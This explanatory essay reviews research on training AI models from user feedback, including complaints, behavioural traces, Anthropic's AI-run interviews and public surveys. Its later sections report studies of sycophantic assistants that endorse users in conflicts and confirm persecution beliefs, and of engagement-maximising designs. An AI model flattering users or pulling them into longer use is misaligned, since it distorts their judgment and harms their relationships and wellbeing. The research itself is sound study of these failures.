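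Choosing conversations because they contained complaints didn't help on WildBench either. Models trained on replacements for randomly chosen answers did at least as well.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) argue that results like these understate the value of user feedback because AI judges can't recognise the improvement it brings. In the experiment described earlier, complaints helped both a large and a small model repair faulty answers from real conversations. But when only the revision that used the complaint had fixed the problem, an AI judge often preferred the revision made without it.

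Unlike the model that checked whether the problem was fixed, the judge was not given the complaint, which put it at a disadvantage when comparing the two revisions.

That checking model is the weak point of the experiment. On 63 real cases, its agreement with a human reader had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.24, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because the checking model also determined which cases were decisive, some of the judge's apparent mistakes may be errors in the check. On the real conversations, the judge chose correctly in 34 percent of decisive cases for the large model and 54 percent for the small one. On answers with planted errors, where kappa was 0.81, those figures rose to 55 and 81 percent. The planted-error results are more trustworthy, but the judge was still wrong or undecided in almost half of the large model's cases.

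The large model was worse at judging the small model's revisions when the error was one it could fix only with feedback. It was right 72 percent of the time on those errors, compared with 88 percent on errors it could fix by itself. If that holds generally, a developer who uses an AI judge will undervalue the complaints that contain the most new information.

Shi and colleagues had found a similar problem. GPT-4 often failed to choose answers written to suit a user's stated preferences until the researchers gave it those preferences as a checklist.

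This only partly defends the complaints in Liu and colleagues' experiment. It fits one side result well. GPT-4o-mini wrote two kinds of replacement for LMSYS answers, one using the user's complaint and one without it. A reward model preferred the one that used the complaint 19 percent of the time when it couldn't read the complaint and 48 percent when it could. The training results are harder to explain this way. GPT-4 graded the answers on both WildBench and MT-Bench, so a bias in the judge would have to lower Mistral's WildBench score by 20 points while still allowing a gain on MT-Bench.

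Don-Yehiya and colleagues also didn't train any models, but they showed that a complaint helps a model fix the answer it refers to, even when the complaint is vague. On planted errors, feedback that named the problem without the solution raised the rate of fixes by about 6 percentage points for the large model and 17 for the small one. Just saying "wrong" raised it by about 3 and 10. These results don't show whether learning from such fixes leads to better answers for other people.

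### Comparing the answer with and without the reply

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) propose a way to train on users' replies without labelling them or using a judge. They observe that a model often answers better after reading the user's reaction, so it can act as its own teacher.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The method uses the probabilities the model gives to every possible next token.

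1. The model reads the conversation so far, x, and writes an answer, y. The training program records the probability of each token in the answer.
2. The user replies with a message, o.
3. The program gives the model the same conversation again, this time with o added as a "future user message" to guide the answer. The model writes nothing new. The program only calculates how probable each token of the original answer would have been.
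4. The program compares the two probabilities for each token. It then adjusts the model so that tokens whose probability rose become more likely in future and tokens whose probability fell become less likely.

The training signal for the token in position i is

Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎) ],

where π stands for the model's probability and y₍<ᵢ₎ for the tokens before that position. The signal is positive if the reply makes the token more likely and negative if it makes it less likely.

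In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model writes "YES, water is wet." and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." Given that reply, "YES" should still be a likely start, but the comma and everything after it should be much less likely. If the probability of the comma drops from 0.50 to 0.05, its signal is log(0.05/0.50), or about −2.3, which trains the model not to continue after "YES". If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.8 to 0.9, its signal is about +0.1. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer, including the correct part.

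The method also avoids the problem of detectors that miss most feedback. If the user moves on to something unrelated, the two sets of probabilities should be nearly the same, so the model learns almost nothing from the exchange.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small open models on about 14,000 of the WildChat conversations that Shi's group had selected. The gains were mostly modest. For Qwen3-8B, the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3 to 51.9 percent, and scores on four other tests rose by one to three points. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1 percent, but its score on difficult mathematics and coding questions fell from 9.0 to 7.8. Older OpenAI models had written the answers in these conversations, so the four models were learning from reactions to other models' mistakes and might learn more from reactions to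 their own answers.

Under idealised assumptions, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that this training implicitly maximises the reward of the user in the conversation. This is useful for personalisation, but users can be pleased for bad reasons. If someone praises an assistant for helping with an improper request, nothing in the formula distinguishes that praise from any other. Using the model as its own teacher gives some protection, because if the model would still refuse after reading a complaint, the training does little to move it towards complying.

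### Training on dissatisfaction

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) relies on complaints being more common than praise. In the version of the WildFeedback data it used, users showed dissatisfaction in about 12 percent of conversations and satisfaction in 5 percent.

They train with direct preference optimisation, a method that takes pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one, without a separate reward model. The worse answer in each pair is one that a real user complained about. The model being trained writes the better answer after reading the complaint and an instruction to improve. In the cover-letter case, the worse answer would be the original letter, and the better one would be a new letter, presumably with the hospital job restored. After each round of training, the improved model writes a new set of better answers.

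Over two rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench, the test on which Liu and colleagues' models got worse when they used the complaints. Its win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 37.7 to 46.6 percent, but only from 39.7 to 42.7 percent after correcting for answer length, so much of the apparent gain probably came from longer answers.

No one checks that the new answer is better than the old one. It may often be better simply because the model in training is newer than the versions of ChatGPT that wrote the old answers. That would also help explain why the WildBench score fell from 48.7 to 37.9 under a rival method, which treated answers that had satisfied users as better than the model's own. Pairing the new answers with randomly chosen old ones would show how much the complaints contribute.

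An earlier comparison of this kind found that user praise added little as a training signal. Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2024) trained a model on about 8,400 answers that users had praised, and GPT-4 chose it over the original model 78 percent of the time. Training on the same number of random chat answers gave 75 percent, so most of the improvement came from training on chat answers of any kind.

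### Copying, editing, leaving and returning

When a user writes nothing after the first answer, the company can infer satisfaction only from the user's behaviour. It may be able to see that the user copied the answer, edited it, left the conversation or came back another day. Each of these actions has several plausible explanations.

| Behaviour | If the answer was good | If it wasn't |
|---|---|---|
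| Copying the answer | The user wants to use it | The user wants to repair it elsewhere, check it or show someone the mistake |
| Editing it lightly | It needed little work | The user was in a hurry or missed an error |
| Editing it heavily | It was a draft worth building on | Most of it was wrong |
| Leaving | The user had what they needed | The user gave up or switched to another assistant |
| Returning | The earlier answer was useful | The problem is still there, or an employer provides no other tool |

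Suppose the cover-letter user notices that the hospital job is missing, copies the letter anyway and adds the job in a word processor. A week later they come back for help with another application. The company's records show a copied answer, a short conversation, no complaint and a returning customer, which all look favourable even though the assistant left out the most important line of the letter. Someone who reads a correct explanation of a medical term and leaves without copying anything looks less satisfied in the same records.

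Edits are the most informative of these traces when the company can see them. If the user had restored the job inside the company's own document editor, the company could have seen exactly what was wrong, as it could from a typed correction. Research cited by Wang and colleagues infers people's preferences from their edits in a writing assistant, and Cursor, a code editor, trains its models on edits that users keep. But an edit can also reflect a change of mind or a request from the user's boss. Text may also go unchanged because nobody read it carefully, a particular danger with code, where a mistake can stay hidden until the program fails.

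Timing can rule out some explanations of a user's behaviour. If someone leaves two seconds after a long answer appears, they haven't read it all, though they may have seen the one number they needed at the top. A company can also count how often people who copy an answer and then reply are complaining, and use that to interpret copying by people who don't reply. This works only if both groups copy for the same reasons.

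An A/B test can show that a new version makes people copy answers more often, but not why. The new version might write better letters, or it might put them in a box with a larger copy button. To find out which, the company could ask a random sample of users, shortly after they copy an answer, whether it did what they needed.

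## Asking users directly through surveys and AI interviews

If the company asked the cover-letter user what happened, the user could explain that they wanted one particular hospital position, and that the assistant should have asked which jobs mattered before cutting any. The company can't learn this from the chat because the user didn't mention it there.

People can also report what happened after their conversations. One user in South Korea told Anthropic that they had talked to Claude instead of to a friend while the friendship was strained, and had lost the friend. In the logs, those conversations could look like a satisfied user returning. Another person, in Germany, wanted AI to clean the windows and empty the dishwasher, to leave time for painting and poetry. Logs of failed requests would miss this wish, because people don't ask chatbots to do physical chores.

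Both answers come from Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026), in which Claude interviewed the participants. Anthropic believes it is the largest qualitative study ever conducted.

### How an AI interview works

Anthropic (2025) describes the tool, called Anthropic Interviewer, in *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer*. The work has three stages.

1. **Planning.** Researchers set a goal, such as finding out how scientists use AI in their daily work. They give Claude standing instructions that include their hypotheses about the group and advice on good interviewing. Claude drafts the questions and the order of the conversation, and the researchers edit the draft.
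2. **Interviewing.** Claude holds a typed conversation of 10 to 15 minutes with each participant. It asks the planned questions and makes up follow-up questions based on the answers.
3. **Analysis.** Claude reads the transcripts alongside the plan, and drafts answers to the research questions with quotations to support them. A separate AI tool groups the transcripts by theme and counts how many people raised each one. Researchers work with Claude on the interpretation.

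A questionnaire with fixed options is cheaper, but like the menus on feedback forms, it misses whatever its designers didn't think of. An open text box avoids that problem, but nobody is there to ask users what they meant.

### The pilot with 1,250 professionals

Anthropic first tried the tool on 1,000 people from a range of occupations, 125 creative professionals and 125 scientists. Anthropic recruited them through crowdworker platforms, but all had a main job other than crowdwork. In a questionnaire that accompanied the interviews, 86 percent of the general group said AI saved them time, and 65 percent were satisfied with its role in their work. In the interviews, 55 percent expressed anxiety about AI's effect on their future.

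The scientists used AI mainly for literature reviews, coding and writing, but many wanted it to generate hypotheses and help design experiments, needs that current products didn't meet. Trust and reliability were the main obstacle in 79 percent of their interviews.

The interviews also revealed contradictions. All 125 creative professionals wanted to stay in control of their work, but many also described moments when the AI had made the creative decisions. One artist put the split at "60% AI, 40% my ideas". A questionnaire only about whether they wanted control would not have shown this.

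### Described use and observed use

In the pilot, 65 percent of participants described AI's main role in their work as augmentation, meaning they work on a task together with the AI. The other 35 percent described it as automation, where the AI does the task for them. Anthropic's latest analysis of real Claude conversations had found 47 percent augmentation and 49 percent automation, with the rest unclassified.

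Anthropic suggests several explanations. The two groups may differ, or the participants may use other companies' assistants for other tasks. They may describe their habits inaccurately, or see their use as more collaborative than it is. They may also rework Claude's output after the chat ends, as the cover-letter user did when they used a word processor to restore the hospital job to their letter. In that case the interview is more accurate, because the log doesn't include the user's later edits and so the work looks automated.

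The two pairs of figures also differ because the interview figures are percentages of people, grouped by their main way of working, while the log figures are percentages of tasks. Suppose 65 of 100 people do 60 percent of their AI tasks collaboratively, and the other 35 do 25 percent of theirs that way. If they all do the same number of tasks, about 48 percent of the tasks are collaborative, even though everyone has described their main use correctly. The 18-point gap is therefore weak evidence that people misreport what they do.

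Participants have some reason to play down automation, since 69 percent of the general group mentioned a stigma around using AI at work. To measure misreporting, Anthropic would have to compare each person's account with that person's own AI conversations. It plans something close to this with scientists who receive its grants, comparing their conversations with what they hope to get from AI.

A later comparison was more reassuring. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) compared people's worries about their own jobs with the share of each job's tasks for which people use Claude. For every 10-percentage-point increase in that share, the proportion of people who saw a threat to their job rose by 1.3 points. People in the quarter with the most exposed jobs by this measure mentioned the worry three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter.

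### 80,508 interviews in a week

For one week in December 2025, Anthropic used a pop-up in the app to invite people with personal Claude accounts to an interview. Only people who had signed up at least two weeks earlier were eligible. The final sample was 80,508 people in 159 countries, who answered in 70 languages.

Claude first asked people what they had last used an AI chatbot for. It then asked, "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" It later asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards that vision, and whether AI could develop in ways that went against that vision or their values.

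Other Claude models then sorted the transcripts. According to benn's *Compacting*, which quotes the study's appendix, Anthropic first had an algorithm cluster the answers to find the categories, and checked the sorting by hand. Each person's wish went into a single category.

| What people most wanted | Share |
|---|---|
| Professional excellence: less routine work, more skilled work | 18.8% |
| Personal transformation: growth, health or emotional support | 13.7% |
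| Life management: help with planning and mental load | 13.5% |
| Time freedom: more time for family, friends and leisure | 11.1% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% |
| Societal transformation, such as curing diseases | 9.4% |
| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% |
| Learning and growth | 8.4% |
| Creative expression | 5.6% |

When Claude asked whether AI had already taken a step towards the wish, 81 percent said yes.

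People had 2.3 worries on average. The most common was unreliability (26.7 percent), followed by jobs and the economy (22.3 percent) and loss of human autonomy (21.9 percent). Nearly as many people worried that AI is too agreeable or permissive (10.8 percent) as that it is too restricted (11.7 percent), so Anthropic can't tell from these totals whether people want a stricter or a looser assistant.

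### From productivity to family dinners

Many people began by talking about productivity, but when Claude asked what it would make possible for them, they often gave a different answer. Someone who had wanted to automate e-mails turned out to want more time with their family. An office worker in Colombia said being more efficient had let them cook with their mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. A freelancer in Japan wanted to spend less brain power on clients and read more books.

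The follow-up affects the table because a person who stops at "automate my e-mails" could be counted under professional excellence, and one who goes on to mention family under time freedom. It can also affect what a company should build. Faster e-mail gives someone more time at home only if their employer doesn't fill the time with more work. About 18 percent of interviewees raised this kind of problem or feared that checking AI's output would use up the time it saved. A freelance software engineer in France said the ratio of work to rest hadn't changed at all.

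But the question also leads people toward certain answers. People asked what productivity is for will probably say family, money, rest or meaning, even if they weren't thinking of it when they opened the app. Anthropic reports that this happened with "many" people, which doesn't show how much it changed the percentages. It could find out by asking the follow-up in a random half of interviews and comparing the two sets of categories.

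### Who answered

The interviewees were active Claude users who accepted a pop-up invitation. People who had tried Claude and given up were unlikely to see it, so the 81 percent figure is hard to apply to anyone else. Anthropic acknowledges that the interviewees had already found enough value in AI to keep using it.

*Compacting* reports that Anthropic also removed about 32,000 of the original 112,846 interviews as "spammy, unserious, or extremely minimal". This filtering is reasonable, but it excludes more than a quarter of participants, and people who give very short answers may want different things from those who write at length.

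Anthropic also concedes that asking about hopes before fears may have made the answers more positive and may have encouraged people to name a fear that mirrored their hope. For example, people who valued AI's emotional support were three times as likely as others to fear depending on it. Anthropic argues that question order would have made such links about equally strong for every topic, but they ranged from 1.6 to 3 times the expected rate. This variation shows that question order can't fully explain the links, though it could still account for much of the weakest one and contribute to all the others.

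### Claude asking about Claude

Anthropic used its own product to invite the participants, interview them and sort their answers. It treats the answers as feedback that it may use to improve its models, so some people may have tried to please or lobby the company. In the pilot, 97.6 percent of participants rated their satisfaction with the interview at 5 or more out of 7. Anthropic acknowledges that people in the pilot may have answered differently because they knew an AI was interviewing them about AI. It also notes that the answers in the larger study were about AI in general, not just Claude.

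The larger study reached the opposite conclusion about honesty. Its appendix, quoted in *Compacting*, reports that people shared grief, money troubles and failed relationships more openly than in ordinary interviews, perhaps because confiding in a machine carries little social risk. They did so even though Claude began by asking them not to share health details or other private information, according to *Anthropic Research Study*, a transcript that one participant posted online.

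The interview format may not be why people gave such personal answers, though. A reader commenting on Hybrid Horizons' *What do you want from AI?* had run large studies inside products using plain open-ended questions, and had also received intensely personal answers. To test whether the format matters, Anthropic would need to give some users the same questions on an ordinary form.

In *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions*, Cotter, De and Kumar (2026) object that Anthropic didn't disclose the instructions or hypotheses behind the follow-up questions. They also argue that an interviewer's background matters, since someone who grew up poor may talk about debt more freely with a person who did too. A good researcher considers and reports such effects, but Claude has no life history to share with participants or account for.

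Human interviewers also steer people, but not all in the same way. The World Bank's *Voices of the Poor*, a study of about 60,000 people in the 1990s, relied on almost 400 researchers, whose individual habits would partly cancel out. A slant in Claude's instructions would affect all 80,508 interviews, and a larger sample wouldn't reduce it. Publishing the instructions would at least let others repeat the interviews with different ones.

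Using Claude to sort the answers adds to this risk. If Claude tends to interpret a wish for productivity as a wish about family, it may ask questions that steer people toward that answer and then sort their answers the same way. Anthropic's hand checks offer some protection. As a further check, people or another company's model could re-sort a random sample without seeing Claude's labels.

The results depend on what the classifier looks for. When asked about their concerns, 26.7 percent of people mentioned unreliability. When Anthropic had Claude search whole interviews for people who found that unreliability got in the way of good decisions, it found 37 percent.

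With so many interviews, chance would shift a figure like 13.7 percent by only about a quarter of a point either way. Classification errors could shift it much more. A classifier that misfiled one interview in twenty would misfile about 4,000, while only about 1,100 interviews separate time freedom from financial independence.

### Wishes without a price

Users who are asked what they would wish for with a magic wand don't have to say what they would give up to get it. Someone might wish for more free time, for example, but an assistant that saves time may do so by checking less or by reading the user's private e-mail.

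Anthropic deals with part of this by separating experience from expectation. Of the people who mentioned benefits for learning, 91 percent described benefits they had already seen. But someone may still value a real benefit less than what they would give up for it. Anthropic would learn more by asking about trade-offs, for example whether people would wait a minute longer for an answer in which the assistant had checked every fact. An A/B test could then show whether they do wait.

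Answers can also change quickly. Several teams that OpenAI funded to collect public views on AI found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update*. Researchers therefore can't tell from a single week of interviews whether an answer reflects a lasting aim or that week's mood.

Anthropic says the interviews inform how it builds Claude, but most of the effects it describes are on research. For its next study, it planned to follow a small group of users to see whether Claude improves their lives over time.

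### A survey of Americans

To hear from people who don't use AI, Anthropic (2026) commissioned a conventional survey, published as *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record*. In November and December 2025, the polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from its online panel. Anthropic weighted the answers to match the population by state, age, gender, education and race or ethnicity.

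People picked their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. Curing diseases came first with 48 percent, and helping people with disabilities second with 36 percent. Therapy and relief from loneliness were near the bottom. Among the Claude users, by contrast, only 9.4 percent mainly wanted societal transformation, while 13.7 percent mainly wanted personal transformation, which included emotional support.

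Claude asked what AI would do "for you", which invites a personal answer, while YouGov asked about hopes for AI and supplied the options. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute their different results to the difference between users and everyone else.

In the survey, 64 percent of Americans were worried about job loss, whereas 22.3 percent of interviewees raised concerns about jobs or the economy. Survey respondents who didn't use AI were more worried than those who used it at work every day (70 percent versus 54 percent). But even 54 percent is more than twice the 24.6 percent of North American interviewees who raised the subject, so most of the gap probably comes from the method. YouGov showed people a list of 20 harms, and Anthropic counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried", while the interviewees had to think of the subject themselves.

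The survey also covered opinions that feedback buttons under a reply can't record. Only 15 percent of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution listed. Seventy-one percent wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, and 47 percent put legal liability for harm among the three best ways to make AI serve humanity. The nurse who objects to AI-written discharge notes could express that view in this survey, but it would be only one of 52,000 answers.

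### Asking about the rules

OpenAI has asked people about its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English.

Without reading OpenAI's Model Spec, each participant saw between 5 and 20 requests on which reasonable people might disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then gave the Model Spec to its GPT-5 Thinking model and had it rank the same answers. People agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements were mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

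The 80 percent agreement is an imperfect measure of public approval of the rules, because some of it may come from the ranking model's training rather than the Spec's text. OpenAI had already trained the model on human preference data, and acknowledges that this probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec.

Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. *Collective alignment* (2025), a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, reproduces one of the accepted changes. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content" that didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new wording allows such content for a broad or unspecified audience, regardless of the topic, politician or party.

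OpenAI did not adopt two requests for more far-reaching changes. Many participants wanted political content tailored to particular audiences, which the company rejected because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but postponed the change until it had better safeguards.

These decisions are defensible, because the participants judged one answer at a time and nobody had asked them to weigh erotica against children's safety, or one persuasive message against a million of them. But OpenAI made the decisions itself, without going back to the participants with the trade-offs or its final proposals.

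### Whether people's reasons predict their choices

The same participants also rated possible features of an answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add features of their own. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, they wanted evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides, and didn't want a one-sided verdict. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used these ratings to test whether the reasons people give match the answers they prefer.

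The researchers used the ratings to build a method for scoring any new answer. They then had 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, rank new answers to 140 of the requests. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. The scores matched the group's combined ranking on about 75 percent of pairs.

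The lower figure means that a company following the group's stated reasons would often choose an answer that the individual user likes less. It doesn't show that people contradict themselves, because the scores came from the whole group's ratings.

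## When what users choose differs from what they endorse or benefit from

To find out whether people contradict themselves, researchers have to compare each person's choices with what that person thinks on reflection, or with how things turned out. Suppose someone starts asking an assistant about film history at 11 p.m., and every answer ends by offering another topic. They are still accepting the offers at 12:30 a.m. The next morning they wish they had gone to bed, but the company's records show a long conversation and no complaints.

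### A user with two sets of preferences

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a mathematical model of this situation. They had social media in mind, but the model also fits an assistant that keeps offering one more answer. They compare the user to a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest likes chips and refills the bowl may be doing what the guest hoped wouldn't happen.

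In the model, two decision-makers share control of the user. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 looks ahead and weighs staying against doing something else. If an item appeals to system 1, the user goes straight on to the next one. System 2 can end the visit only when an item doesn't appeal to system 1. System 2 also decides whether to open the product, taking system 1's habits into account, and stays away if it expects the visit not to be worth the time.

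Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in that time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 wants another.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to system 1, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

The average length of a visit is

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p) items,

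and the average net benefit to system 2 is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In both formulas, the first term covers the part of the visit that system 2 wants. The second covers the part after that, when system 1 continues the visit and the user only loses time.

For the film fan, let W be 1, v be 1.4 and q be 0.8. Under System 2's preferences, the fan would then read five answers on average and gain 0.4 from each. The table shows the results as the company makes the offers at the end of each answer harder to resist.

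| Chance that an answer pulls the user on (p) | Answers per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 2 |
| 50% | 6 | 1 |
| 60% | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| 67% | 7 | 0 |
| 75% | None, because a visit would cost the user 1 | 0 |

An A/B test of the first two versions would show visits getting 20 percent longer, and the company would probably release the second version, even though it is half as good in the user's considered judgment. More interesting answers could have lengthened visits by the same amount. If q rose from 0.8 to 0.833 and p stayed at zero, the user would also read six answers, but the benefit would rise to 2.4. The company can't tell from the length of the visit which of these changes has happened.

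Engagement peaks where the user's benefit reaches zero, and any more pull makes the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues connect this with people who publicly delete their accounts, who are often among the heaviest users. The company can't use retention to predict when users will quit, because they keep coming back as long as a visit is worth anything.

Some pull can be good for users if the more compelling answers are also better. Suppose the value of each answer is 1.4 plus 0.8 times p. Visits keep getting longer as p increases, but the benefit rises from 2 to 3 as p goes from zero to 50 percent, then falls to 2 at 75 percent and to zero at about 84 percent.

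The company in the model wants to maximise users' benefit and goes wrong only because it treats their behaviour as proof of what they want. The model may be too optimistic in assuming that users can estimate how much a visit will benefit them. People who can't may keep returning even when the visits leave them worse off.

### What Twitter's users watched and what they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the two kinds of preference on Twitter. The site's main ranking predicted which tweets each user would reply to, share or linger over. Twitter's A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with a list of the newest tweets from accounts they followed.

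In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from each version of their timeline. They then went through the roughly twenty tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

Overall, users preferred the tweets from the engagement ranking by only 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the answers vary). For political tweets, they preferred the plain list by 0.18. The political tweets that the engagement ranking selected expressed much more anger (by 0.75 standard deviations) and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (by 0.17).

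The ranking that people spent more time on therefore showed them political tweets they wanted less. The difference in preference is small, though, and the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

Milli and colleagues also re-sorted each person's tweets by that person's answers. The new top ten tweets were less angry and partisan than the engagement ranking's top ten. But nearly all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The method could choose from only about twenty tweets, half of them picked for engagement, so there may have been few polite tweets from opponents to promote. Even so, following what people say they want may leave them hearing less from people who disagree with them.

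A quick yes or no about a tweet probably involves more thought than lingering does, but it still falls short of a reflective preference.

### Better work and lower ratings

When people use an assistant for work, researchers can compare users' ratings with the quality of the result. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) did this at Microsoft Research with 297 American workers. Each worker wrote two professional briefs with an AI assistant, one about a four-day week for city employees and one about introducing hybrid work at a client company.

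For the first brief, 153 randomly chosen participants used an interface that made them plan before the assistant wrote anything. One panel had questions about the message, the reader and what the brief should achieve, and a second helped them divide the task into parts. The other 144 participants had the same chat and editor without the panels, and nobody had the panels for the second brief.

An AI judge scored all 594 briefs on a four-point scale after the researchers stripped out the formatting. After adjustment for factors such as writing skill and experience with AI, the planning group scored 0.089 points higher on the first brief and 0.070 higher on the second. These are small effects, equal to 0.28 and 0.23 when divided by the spread of the scores. Human raters scored 107 of the briefs and found a gap of about 0.44 points on both tasks, but they saw the original formatting, and the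 planning group's briefs had more visible headings.

The planning group wrote better briefs but rated the assistant 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale. They also felt less in control and found the first task more demanding.

Three days later, the researchers asked participants what they had written about. In the planning group, 65 percent remembered the topic of the first brief, compared with 46 percent of the others. For the second brief, the figures were 54 and 38 percent. Adjusted for differences between participants, the planning group's odds of remembering were about five times as high as the others' for the first brief and four times as high for the second.

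This evidence is weak. Only 159 people answered, and the plausible range for the first of those ratios is 1.2 to 21. The scoring was also lenient, since naming the topic of either brief counted as correct. Kewenig and colleagues did not preregister the study by committing to their hypotheses and analyses in advance, which matters most when results, like these, are only just statistically significant.

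The lower helpfulness ratings may have been justified. The planning group spent 28 minutes on the first brief and the others spent 16, and someone in a hurry could reasonably decide that a slightly better brief wasn't worth the extra time. But participants gave these ratings before they wrote the second brief, so they couldn't know that it would also be better and would take them no longer than it took the other group.

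A company that chose between the two interfaces by helpfulness ratings would drop the panels. It might make the same mistake with an assistant that asks which jobs matter before shortening a cover letter, because users tend not to give clarifying questions a thumbs-up.

### Assistants that take the user's side

Flattery can be pleasant at first but unhelpful later, the reverse of the planning panels. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with an assistant for eight turns. The assistant either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it.

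Participants who received endorsement from the assistant felt more in the right afterwards, by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 0.49 points. They also rated the answers higher in quality, trusted the assistant more and were more inclined to use it again.

In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person to be in the wrong. The assistant's endorsement had larger effects in these experiments. Its influence on participants' judgment did not detectably change when its tone was warm or machine-like, or when participants were told that the reply came from a human. Participants often called the flattering assistant "objective" or "fair", so a survey asking whether the assistant was honest might well have missed the problem.

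A weakness of the experiment with real conflicts is that nobody knew who had been right. The critical assistant disapproved whether or not the participant was right, so some participants may have lost confidence in a correct position. The imagined dilemmas are better evidence of harm because they at least had an outside verdict. None of the experiments had a neutral assistant. Cheng and colleagues say that people often took neutral answers as approval.

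In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried three unlabeled assistants, one agreeable, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6 percent wanted to continue with the agreeable one. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

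In a longer experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues divided 1,364 people between the three assistants and a group without one. Those with an assistant discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. The agreeable assistant made people feel more understood, but afterwards they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They did not spend less time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had planned this comparison only as exploratory.

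They also ran a 1,099-person experiment on conflicts. One conversation with the agreeable assistant didn't make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral assistant did. The two teams measured different things, but this result suggests that some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found came from criticism rather than flattery.

Harm to judgment is easier to establish when there is a right answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers with a chatbot's help. Chatbots instructed to supply examples that confirmed the user's guess made people less likely to find the rule and more confident in their guesses, and ordinary chatbots had the same effect. Random examples that fit the rule worked better, because some of them contradicted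 what people expected.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested whether users welcome an assistant that flatters less than usual. They told one version of an OpenAI model to put accuracy before agreement. On factual questions where a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, this version ended up correct 82 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the ordinary model and 9 percent for a version told to flatter heavily.

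In discussions of public policy with 200 people, the accurate version got the worst ratings. On five-point scales, it scored 0.78 points below the ordinary model for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. The flattering versions did no better than the ordinary model, which already agreed with users a lot. Another 198 people used the assistants for feedback on their e-mails, and their final e-mails were about equally good whichever version they used.

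A company guided by such ratings would therefore avoid making its assistant less agreeable, but would have little reason to make it more agreeable. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o did make the assistant more agreeable, and users in the A/B test still seemed to like it. Naveed and Fain's instructions changed the assistant's manner as well as its willingness to disagree, so users may have disliked only its manner. A more tactful version might be just as accurate without lowering the ratings.

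### Ratings from people who hand over their judgment

*Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, examines 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for related problems. The paper counts a conversation as disempowering if it moves the user towards false beliefs, value judgments that aren't really the user's own, or actions that conflict with the user's values. In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' theories that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them. In others, it called a partner "toxic" or wrote romantic messages that the user seemed to send word for word.

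A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly had Claude rate a conversation's potential for disempowerment. The most common kind of severe potential was for false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1 percent of those about software.

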